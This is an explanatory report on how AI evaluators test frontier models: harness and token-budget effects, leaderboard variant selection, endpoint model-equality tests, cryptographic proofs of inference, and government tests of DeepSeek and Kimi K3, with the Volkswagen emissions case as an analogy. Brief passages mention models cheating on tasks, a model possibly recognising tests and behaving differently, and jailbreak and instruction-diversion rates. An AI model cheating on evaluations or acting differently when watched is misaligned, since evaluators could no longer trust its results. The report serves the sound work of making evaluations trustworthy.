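METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It also suspects that the harness's prompts affect how often a model cheats, which may be another way the choice of harness changes the score.

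### Does Codex make a better test?

The evidence on harnesses is more mixed than that on budgets. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared Codex and Claude Code with its own general-purpose harnesses. It resampled the results many times and counted how often each harness did better. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate Triframe harness in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

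One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check on the work as it happens. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more for the user, even though METR's tasks have no user. METR tested older models and says its versions of the two products were a little rough. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator shouldn't assume Codex is the strongest available set-up just because OpenAI makes it.

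*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the harness made a big difference to some models and very little to others. Starace, an independent researcher, ran five models in three harnesses on 139 general-assistant questions, with three attempts at each. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness for Claude Opus 4.7 reached 28 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was about 6 points on those questions and about 4 on the easier ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the data didn't support this.

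The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace didn't test Codex, so the small gap for GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether the model would do better with Codex.

OpenAI's advice also has a conflict of interest, because the company is helping to design tests of its own models. This is less worrying when the tests measure dangerous abilities, because most of the advice tends to raise scores, and a company trying to make its model look harmless would want lower ones. OpenAI also describes Codex as a minimum, so evaluators can use something better.

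OpenAI's advice on comparisons is more doubtful. OpenAI suggests that evaluators could use the open-source version of Codex as the fixed harness for testing different companies' models. But Codex is optimised for OpenAI's models, as METR points out, and a rival model could lose points because the software is unfamiliar. OpenAI reasonably warns that an excessive budget can exaggerate a weakness in safeguards, but a company could use this argument to dismiss an unwelcome finding. The evaluator should decide and record how large a budget an attacker could have before the test begins.

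OpenAI can also influence what the public learns after a test. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside assessors to get written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. The excerpts come from agreements with third-party assessors and don't show what terms the government institutes have.

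### How to separate the harness from the model

AISI acknowledged in its March study that it couldn't say precisely how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the model. To find out, an evaluator has to run every model in every harness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models get these scores:

| | Codex | Evaluator's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
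| Model B | 45% | 52% |

An evaluator that tested A only in Codex and B only in its own harness would report that A was 8 points better. In the full table, A leads by 15 points in Codex and trails by 2 in the evaluator's harness. Moving to Codex adds 10 points to A's score and subtracts 7 from B's. Statisticians call the 17-point difference between these effects the interaction. When it is this large, which model is better depends on the harness, so the report should give all four scores.

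For a new OpenAI model, the smallest useful comparison would run that model and an older one, each in Codex and in the evaluator's own harness. A third harness from another company would help show whether Codex gives OpenAI's models an advantage. The tasks, tools, scoring rules and token limits should be the same throughout. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same token limits, compaction settings and rules for resubmitting answers to every model. This allows evaluators to compare models under one set of rules, but they would also need to vary the harness to learn how it affects the results.

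METR's procedure has some safeguards against mistakes. It chooses and adjusts the harness on a small set of development tasks, then uses separate tasks for the real test so that it can't tune the harness to the test tasks. It makes six attempts at each task, and people review runs flagged for possible cheating. In the comparison with Codex and Claude Code, METR also read transcripts from tasks where those products did unusually badly. It found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, which would otherwise have looked like a weakness in the harness.

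The evaluator can use one set of runs to measure performance at several token budgets. It runs every attempt with a high limit, then counts any attempt that had not finished by, say, 10 million tokens as a failure at that budget. METR used this method to check whether it had given the agents enough tokens. The results are only approximate if the harness shows the agent how many tokens remain, because an agent with a smaller allowance might work differently.

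Testing two models with two harnesses on 100 tasks, with six attempts at each, takes 2,400 runs. This would cost about $24,000 at the average of about $10 a run that AISI reported for its 50-million-token limit. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model, and evaluators have sometimes had less than a week before a release. They could save time by running the older model in advance, provided they keep the same versions of both harnesses.

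Even this design can't completely separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because a developer may train a model to work well in the developer's own harness. Part of the harness's apparent contribution would then be a skill the model has learned. METR raised this possibility about GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that it did not include in the comparison. The distinction may not matter much for a safety decision, because an attacker can use the model and the harness together.

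### Tests the developer has not seen

Even a good harness can't produce valid results if the model was trained on the answers. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and AISI and METR keep many of their tasks private. But testing a closed model sends the questions to the developer's servers, so keeping them secret depends on the no-logging guarantees that evaluators ask for.

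In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that keeps test data away from developers. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers give NIST an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST tests the models on the hidden data in a closed environment and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty. It posts results for all submitted systems, according to the *AITE Overview*, so a developer can't withhold a bad score after taking part.

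The first three tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that can hold single electrons), with 641 trials; variants in the human genome, with 10,000; and public safety events in video images, with 3,000. None measures dangerous capabilities, so the programme cannot replace CAISI's work, but an evaluator could use the same arrangement for cyber or biological tests.

At launch NIST had results for only one model, listed as "Example Model 1". In the genome test, a model judges whether a set of variants has been correctly identified. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the example model an average error rate of 0.56, which is the average of its rates of wrongly answering yes and wrongly answering no. Always answering yes would produce rates of 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5, so the example model did slightly worse than that. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance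 on new data and tasks, because the programme still covers so little data and so few tasks.

Withholding test data mainly keeps models from seeing the questions in advance. Participation is voluntary and developers choose which model to submit, so NIST would need other evidence, such as a statistical comparison of answers, to show that the submitted model is the one customers use. Withholding the questions also makes it harder for outsiders to check them for wrong labels or ambiguous wording. NIST publishes a plan for each test, but when a model scores below chance, other researchers would want to see the questions too.

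## Llama 4 and the problem of knowing which model is being tested

A developer that chooses which model to submit for a test can submit one that customers never get. Meta did this in April 2025 on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question and picks the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 30-point lead should win about 54% of its matchups.

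### Second place for one Maverick, 32nd for the other

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, advertised "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. LMArena soon added the downloadable version to its leaderboard, where The Decoder found it in 32nd place on 12 April.

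Meta didn't deny the difference. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes a spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, as saying that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this was a "chat optimized version". The name on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, hinted at this. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. But nothing on the leaderboard warned readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

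LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it also changed its own rules. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves.

The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder noted that the gaps between scores are often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Visitors vote for the answers they like, and Meta had optimised the experimental version to produce such answers.

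The experimental Maverick was also one of many variants Meta tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google had tested 10. LMArena let companies test several variants at once without having to release them or say whose they were.

Choosing the highest-rated of many variants can raise a score even when none of them is better, because each rating rests on a limited number of votes and so contains some random error. If all 27 variants had been equally good, the top one would still, on average, have scored about two standard errors above its true rating. The leaderboard could correct for this by rating the chosen variant again on fresh votes, or by publishing the results for all the variants.

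### Comparing an endpoint with a known model

LMArena could test the released Maverick because Meta had published its weights. Public weights also let an outsider check whether a company's endpoint serves the model it advertises. The outsider runs a reference copy of the model, sends the same question many times to the copy and the endpoint with the same settings, and compares how often each answer comes back.

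Suppose the reference gives a certain answer in 600 of 1,000 samples, and the endpoint gives it in 550 of 1,000. The auditor works out how large a gap chance alone would usually produce:

- Share of that answer in both samples together: (600 + 550) / 2,000 = 0.575
- Standard error of the gap: √(0.575 × 0.425 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0221
- z = (0.60 − 0.55) / 0.0221 ≈ 2.26

A z of 2.26 gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the endpoint were serving the reference model, a gap of five points or more in either direction would appear in about 2% of such comparisons. At the common threshold of 0.05, the auditor would conclude that the two differ.

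With 100 samples from each, the same percentages would give a z of about 0.7, which is not statistically significant. Even with 1,000 samples from each, the test would miss a real gap of five points nearly 40% of the time. It can also raise false alarms. An auditor who tries 20 questions on an endpoint that serves the claimed model has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, and so needs a stricter threshold for each question.

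A low p-value also doesn't show what caused the gap. The provider may have changed the temperature, added a system prompt, stored the weights with less numerical precision to save money (quantisation), or sent some requests to a different model. If a cheaper model that gives the answer only 10% of the time handled one request in ten, the endpoint's overall rate would be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%, as in the example.

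### Tests on whole texts

Counting one short answer ignores most of what a language model writes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole passages instead. Their best test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It does this for pairs of reference answers, for pairs of endpoint answers, and for mixed pairs with one of each. The result is:

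average match within the reference sample + average match within the endpoint sample − 2 × average match in mixed pairs

If both samples come from the same model, mixed pairs match about as often as pairs from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the auditor can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recompute the result each time. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a result at least as large as the original.

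Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia, and took an average of 10 samples per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, meaning it typically detected them about three times in four. It detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time. It detected swaps between models from different families every time, but some swaps within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. The test was weakest against a mild reduction in numerical precision.

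The team then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. It found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from those weights than a completely different model would have been. This doesn't prove that any provider was cheating, because faulty software can have the same effect.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) deals more directly with dishonest providers. It applied the test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to commercial models. One service's "GPT-5" gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 on maths and science questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a provider as honest, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected.

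*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to distinguish model swaps from honest changes of settings. Its audit flagged 78% of swaps and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of changes in reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering. An auditor should therefore find out the reasoning effort setting before alleging a swap.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a way to detect providers that swap the model on only a small share of requests, which saves money and leaves most answers untouched. The auditor uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to produce each response. An occasional very unlikely response can reveal the substitute, even if the average likelihood looks normal.

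### When only the developer has the weights

None of this helps a government evaluator testing an unreleased closed model, because the evaluator has no reference copy to compare the endpoint's answers with, however many it samples. *Real Money, Fake Models* could use OpenAI's own service as the reference for checking a reseller, but in a pre-deployment test the developer's own service is the one that needs checking.

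Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could alter a model's answers for a small group, or even one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. A company could use the same means to give an evaluator's account a different version of the model from the one other users get.

After release, an evaluator can partly check whether the public product matches the model it tested. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an endpoint's current output with earlier samples to see whether it has changed. An evaluator could do the same with answers saved from its pre-deployment test. Those answers would have to come from the ordinary version, because customers don't get the helpful-only one. The check comes too late to affect the release decision, and a difference may only reflect a late update. But it takes so few resources that evaluators could do it routinely.

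Before release, the evaluator needs evidence about what is running on the developer's machines. It can get this evidence in three main ways, each of which requires trusting something different.

#### A fingerprint of the weights

A hash, or fingerprint, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model produces a different hash. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers private AI hosting, splits the weights into blocks, calculates a hash for each, and then hashes those hashes together until only one remains. It publishes the final hash as its commitment to a particular set of weights.

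Anyone can recompute the fingerprint if the weights are open. If they are closed, an outsider can only see whether the developer gives the same fingerprint for the tested and released models. The developer could still publish one model's fingerprint and run another model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) gets closer to the running model by taking a compact fingerprint of its internal activity as it writes an answer, but the checker needs the weights to reproduce that activity.

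#### Attested hardware

Some processors can measure the software they load and sign the measurement with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider who checks the signature gets evidence of what the machine is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that modern CPUs and some AI chips already have this feature. Tinfoil combines this feature with its fingerprint, so the server checks the weights against the published hash as it reads them from disk.

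The evaluator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software that took the measurements, and that nobody has physically tampered with the machine. This last assumption is a problem when the company being tested owns the machine. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* excludes physical attacks on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, from the guarantee.

A signed measurement is also useless to anyone who doesn't know what the correct measurement should be. According to a Google document quoted by noze, machines in Google's private AI service get their credentials only after a check against "internal reference values". This protects the service from tampering, but an outsider who can't see those values has to take Google's word for them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design to protect customers' data and the company's weights, but an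 evaluator would want to use it to check up on the company itself.

#### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the machine running the model. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker that a provider ran the model correctly, without revealing the weights. The difficulty has always been how much computation these proofs require.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes its two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. After the model answers a request, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced that answer.

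Anthropic tested FlashProve on the public weights of Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a single H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens takes up 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds without the weights. The article also reports that proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That is a lot of computation, but the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

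FlashProve can't yet cover the tests that matter most to governments. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while AISI lets an agent use up to 100 million tokens in one attempt at a cyber range. Even if an evaluator could cut such a run into small enough pieces, one H100 would need more than ten days to prove it, and checking the proofs one after another would take 19 days.

Spot checks would take much less computation. If a developer had used a different model for 1% of requests, checking 300 requests at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951). This works only if the developer can't predict which requests the evaluator will check. FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has answered, so the evaluator could wait until then to choose.

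The evaluator also has to trust the software. Claude helped write it, and an AI model's choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But as Pogorelec reports, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand, which people outside Anthropic can do because the code is public.

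A proof of this kind covers only the weights. It would have distinguished Meta's two versions of Maverick if their weights differed. It might well have failed to reveal the faulty configuration in the GPT-5.5 version that OpenAI gave AISI, because many safeguards run outside the model. To know that customers were getting the model it had tested, the evaluator would also need proofs from the public product, made with the same commitment.

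Constantin lists independent evaluators among the possible users, but no developer offers them such proofs yet. Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### DeepSeek on the government's own machines

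With an open-weight model, a government can avoid most of these difficulties by downloading the weights and running them itself. It then knows which model it is testing, the developer can't see the questions, and nobody can change the model during the test.

CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran them from downloaded weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it built with universities and other federal agencies.

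The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (wording requests to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task.

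CAISI's comparison of safeguards may be uneven. It didn't have the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so it could test them only through a service, which may include filters outside the model. DeepSeek's weights came without any filters that the company may add to its own app. The 94% is therefore a fair figure for a business that runs the weights itself, but it may not apply to users of DeepSeek's app.

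The presentation of the results was also political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which also promotes American technology. CAISI ran the weights itself, so it did not depend on DeepSeek, but its own government still had an interest in the result.

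Anyone with enough hardware can download the same three models and repeat the public benchmarks, but not the private ones. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 has the same limit. It put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models on nine benchmarks, and NIST describes two of the nine as held-out, meaning their questions aren't public. One of these is PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built.

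Comparisons over time can also be difficult. When CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for censorship, it used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek. NIST (2025) therefore warned readers not to compare the two models' scores directly.

Critics have also objected that some results were published late or not at all. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the department in August that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. Even when a model's weights are open and outsiders can run their own tests, a government doesn't have to publish what it finds.

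### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

The dates suggest that the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 took place before the model's weights were public. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched K3 as an online service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Until the weights were released, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out, outside developers couldn't inspect the model or run it themselves. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline.

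Speed mattered because the weights can't be recalled once they are released. But moving quickly meant that the institutes lost some of the advantages of an open model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". It doesn't explain what these specifics were or how the institutes confirmed that they were testing the model Moonshot was about to release.

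They used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and it gets partial credit for completing some of the steps. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the last step, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

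The other test, The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

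The gap to the American leaders is large enough to be convincing, but the individual figures are rough. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. K3's overall cyber score also has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms, so success there is weak evidence that it could attack a well-protected company.

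The institutes also didn't test all the models under the same conditions. The closed American models had their system-level safeguards switched off. K3 kept its safeguards, but these didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so they probably had little effect on its scores. Safeguards also matter less for an open-weight model because, as NIST notes in its report on GLM-5.2, people who host such a model themselves can bypass them.

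Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported, so any well-equipped laboratory can now run ExploitBench on K3 and compare its score with the institutes' 32%. The Last Ones appears to be one of the private tests, so outsiders can't repeat that half of the assessment. If a laboratory's ExploitBench score were very different, the cause could be its harness, its settings or a difference between the hosted model and the released one. To rule out a difference between the models, someone would need samples saved from Moonshot's service in July to compare with the released model's output.

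## Volkswagen and products that recognise a test

An evaluator can be sure it has the right product and still get a misleading result, because some products behave differently when tested. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States whose software ran the pollution controls fully during official emissions tests and cut them back on the road. Government laboratories could therefore learn very little about the cars' emissions in ordinary driving, even when their measurements were accurate.

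### How regulators approved cars

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a new car model in the United States. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the process. The manufacturer tests the car and submits the results. The EPA then retests some models at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, choosing some at random and others because of a particular risk. California issues its own approvals through the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

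The tests take place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main schedule, the Federal Test Procedure, simulates about 31 minutes of city driving. Four others cover highway driving, hard acceleration, air conditioning and cold weather. The schedules are public, so every manufacturer faces the same test and any suitable laboratory can repeat it.

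The manufacturer also has to list and justify every feature that senses driving conditions and adjusts the emission controls in response. Some are legal, such as those that protect the engine from damage. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason is a defeat device, and EPA won't certify a car that has one. But EPA relied on manufacturers to declare such features.

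After sale, manufacturers still had to test customers' cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles. EPA tested some too, though only a few dozen a year according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act*. Regulators were already getting results from cars that the manufacturer hadn't chosen from the production line for them, but these tests didn't expose Volkswagen because they used the same laboratory schedules.

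European regulators also approved new models using laboratory tests that followed a published speed schedule. Their rules were weaker in that, as the Congressional Research Service notes, EU standards applied only when a car was new, with no surveillance testing later.

### How the software recognised a test

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's statement of facts, attached to Volkswagen's plea agreement, Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 when its managers realised they couldn't build a car that met the new limit on nitrogen oxides and would also attract enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software to get around the emissions test. Some of them objected, but a senior manager told them to go ahead and not to get caught.

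Full emission control had drawbacks. On Audi's larger engines, it used more of the urea solution that breaks down nitrogen oxides, so the car would have needed a bigger tank for the solution, leaving less boot space. On other engines, reducing nitrogen oxides produced more soot, which wore out the soot filter.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues took the software apart and worked out how it recognised a test. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If these were within wide limits, as they usually were, it switched on a setting labelled "acoustic condition", which kept the emission controls working properly.

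The software then tracked how far the car had travelled and how long it had taken. For each of several official tests, it stored the shortest and longest distance a car following that test could have covered by each moment. If the car's distance fell outside that range, the software ruled out the test for the rest of the trip. For example, a car driving at 100 km/h covers 10 km in six minutes, far more than the city test does in that time, so the software would rule out the city test. Once it had ruled out every stored test, it switched to road mode.

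This design was unlikely to miss a test, which would have exposed Volkswagen, but it could mistake ordinary driving for one. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software to start in road mode and to check for movement of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Volkswagen added the change to cars already on the road through a software update in 2014, and told regulators that the update would improve the cars.

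EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for missing the software: diesels were a tiny part of the American car market, Volkswagen hadn't declared the software, and EPA had relied entirely on standard tests. Outside experts agreed that there had been no clear warning sign. Still, EPA had seen a similar trick before. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and the official test at the time ran with it off. EPA later added an air-conditioning test, but that test also followed a published schedule that software could recognise. The number of test profiles in Volkswagen's software grew from five to seven and then to ten.

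### Three cars on California's roads

European researchers had already found that diesel cars emitted more on the road than in laboratory tests. On certain routes, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had measured average nitrogen oxide emissions at four to seven times the limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how similar cars performed in the United States, where the limits were stricter. It hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to their presentation (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

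Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars, labelled A, B and C. They rented A and C from separate agencies and got B from a private owner. The report did not name the makes, but West Virginia University's news service later identified the two high emitters, A and B, as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). C was a BMW. To control nitrogen oxides, A used a trap that stores them and periodically breaks them down, while B and C used urea.

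Each car carried a portable gas analyser, its gas bottles, a driver and a passenger. The routes included a highway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. The team drove most routes twice, changing drivers between runs. It also tested cars A and B on the dynamometer at CARB's certification laboratory. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions in grams per kilometre. The limit was 0.043.

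| Test | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C (BMW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Federal Test Procedure | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, car A emitted about 14 to 35 times the limit and car B about 8 to 19 times.

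The team could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, since diesels pollute most just after a cold start. The portable analyser wasn't reading too high either, since its nitrogen oxide readings on car B were slightly lower than those from CARB's laboratory equipment.

But the study couldn't show that anyone had cheated. Thompson and colleagues suggested that Car B might have too small a catalyst, or might inject less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. They also limited their conclusions to the three cars. This caution was reasonable because a high reading on a steep climb may only mean that the emission controls can't handle the load. The BMW, for example, stayed fairly close to the limit on most routes but emitted nearly ten times as much on the mountain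 road. The Volkswagens' results were harder to explain this way because both cars averaged far more than the limit on every route in the table. Car B did meet the limit on flat stretches of a longer trip to Washington State, at a steady highway speed with cruise control on, but its average for that trip was still about six times the limit.

The laboratory figures also show the limits of replication. Car B averaged 0.016 grams in three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the standard error of the average is 0.002 / √3, or about 0.0012. With 300 runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.0001, but the laboratory still wouldn't know that the same car emitted 50 times as much in Los Angeles. Repeating a test under the same conditions can expose a false report, a faulty instrument or a lucky run, but it can't show whether the figure holds under other conditions.

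Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but an AI model may recognise one without being designed to, as AISI's work with Claude suggests. There may therefore be no hidden feature for the developer to declare or for an inspector to find.

### From the road tests to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. According to the Justice Department's statement of facts, they formed a task force to answer regulators' questions, and managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year, the company gave false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems, and offered fixes that didn't address the cause.

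CARB, working with EPA, ran more tests of its own and asked increasingly specific questions. Unlike the university, the regulators could also keep Volkswagen's next models off the market. When they threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 cars, Volkswagen's managers prepared a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015. An employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and EPA made the case public on 18 September.

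Testing had shown that something was wrong, but regulators learned the cause from a Volkswagen employee. Without that disclosure, they might have needed much longer to prove what the software did.

The larger engines show what can happen when a regulator accepts a company's word. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve Audi's new 3.0-litre diesels until the company confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. After the September admission, EPA began testing every 2015 and 2016 light-duty diesel model on sale in the country. By 2 November it had accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in the larger engines too, with emissions up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen denied the accusation that day, but Audi admitted to EPA about two weeks later that it was true.

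As Volkswagen prepared to confess, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. Its civil and criminal penalties in the federal case came to $4.3 billion.

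### Tests that manufacturers can't predict

A week after the case became public, EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car using any driving pattern or conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. EPA calls this special testing, and it includes variations on the standard driving schedules, new schedules, and road tests with portable equipment. EPA kept the standard tests because they let it compare cars fairly.

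Small variations in the test might not have caught Volkswagen. Contag and colleagues found that some of the stored profiles were loose, and that one fitted ten different official tests. A modified schedule could have stayed within such a profile and left the car in test mode. A road trip with ordinary turns and changes of speed is much less likely to fit a stored profile.

Road results vary more, however. Car A's highway emissions rose from 0.41 to 0.81 grams between two runs, one of which took place in rush-hour traffic while the car was burning soot out of its filter. A modest excess on one trip therefore doesn't prove a violation, but a regulator can demand an explanation for a large or repeated excess, as CARB did.

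Special testing led EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of using a defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 trucks. In 2018 the inspector general concluded that EPA's controls now gave reasonable, though not absolute, assurance of catching fraud. The inspector general's office also asked EPA to give special testing a formal role in the programme and to make better use of remote sensing data.

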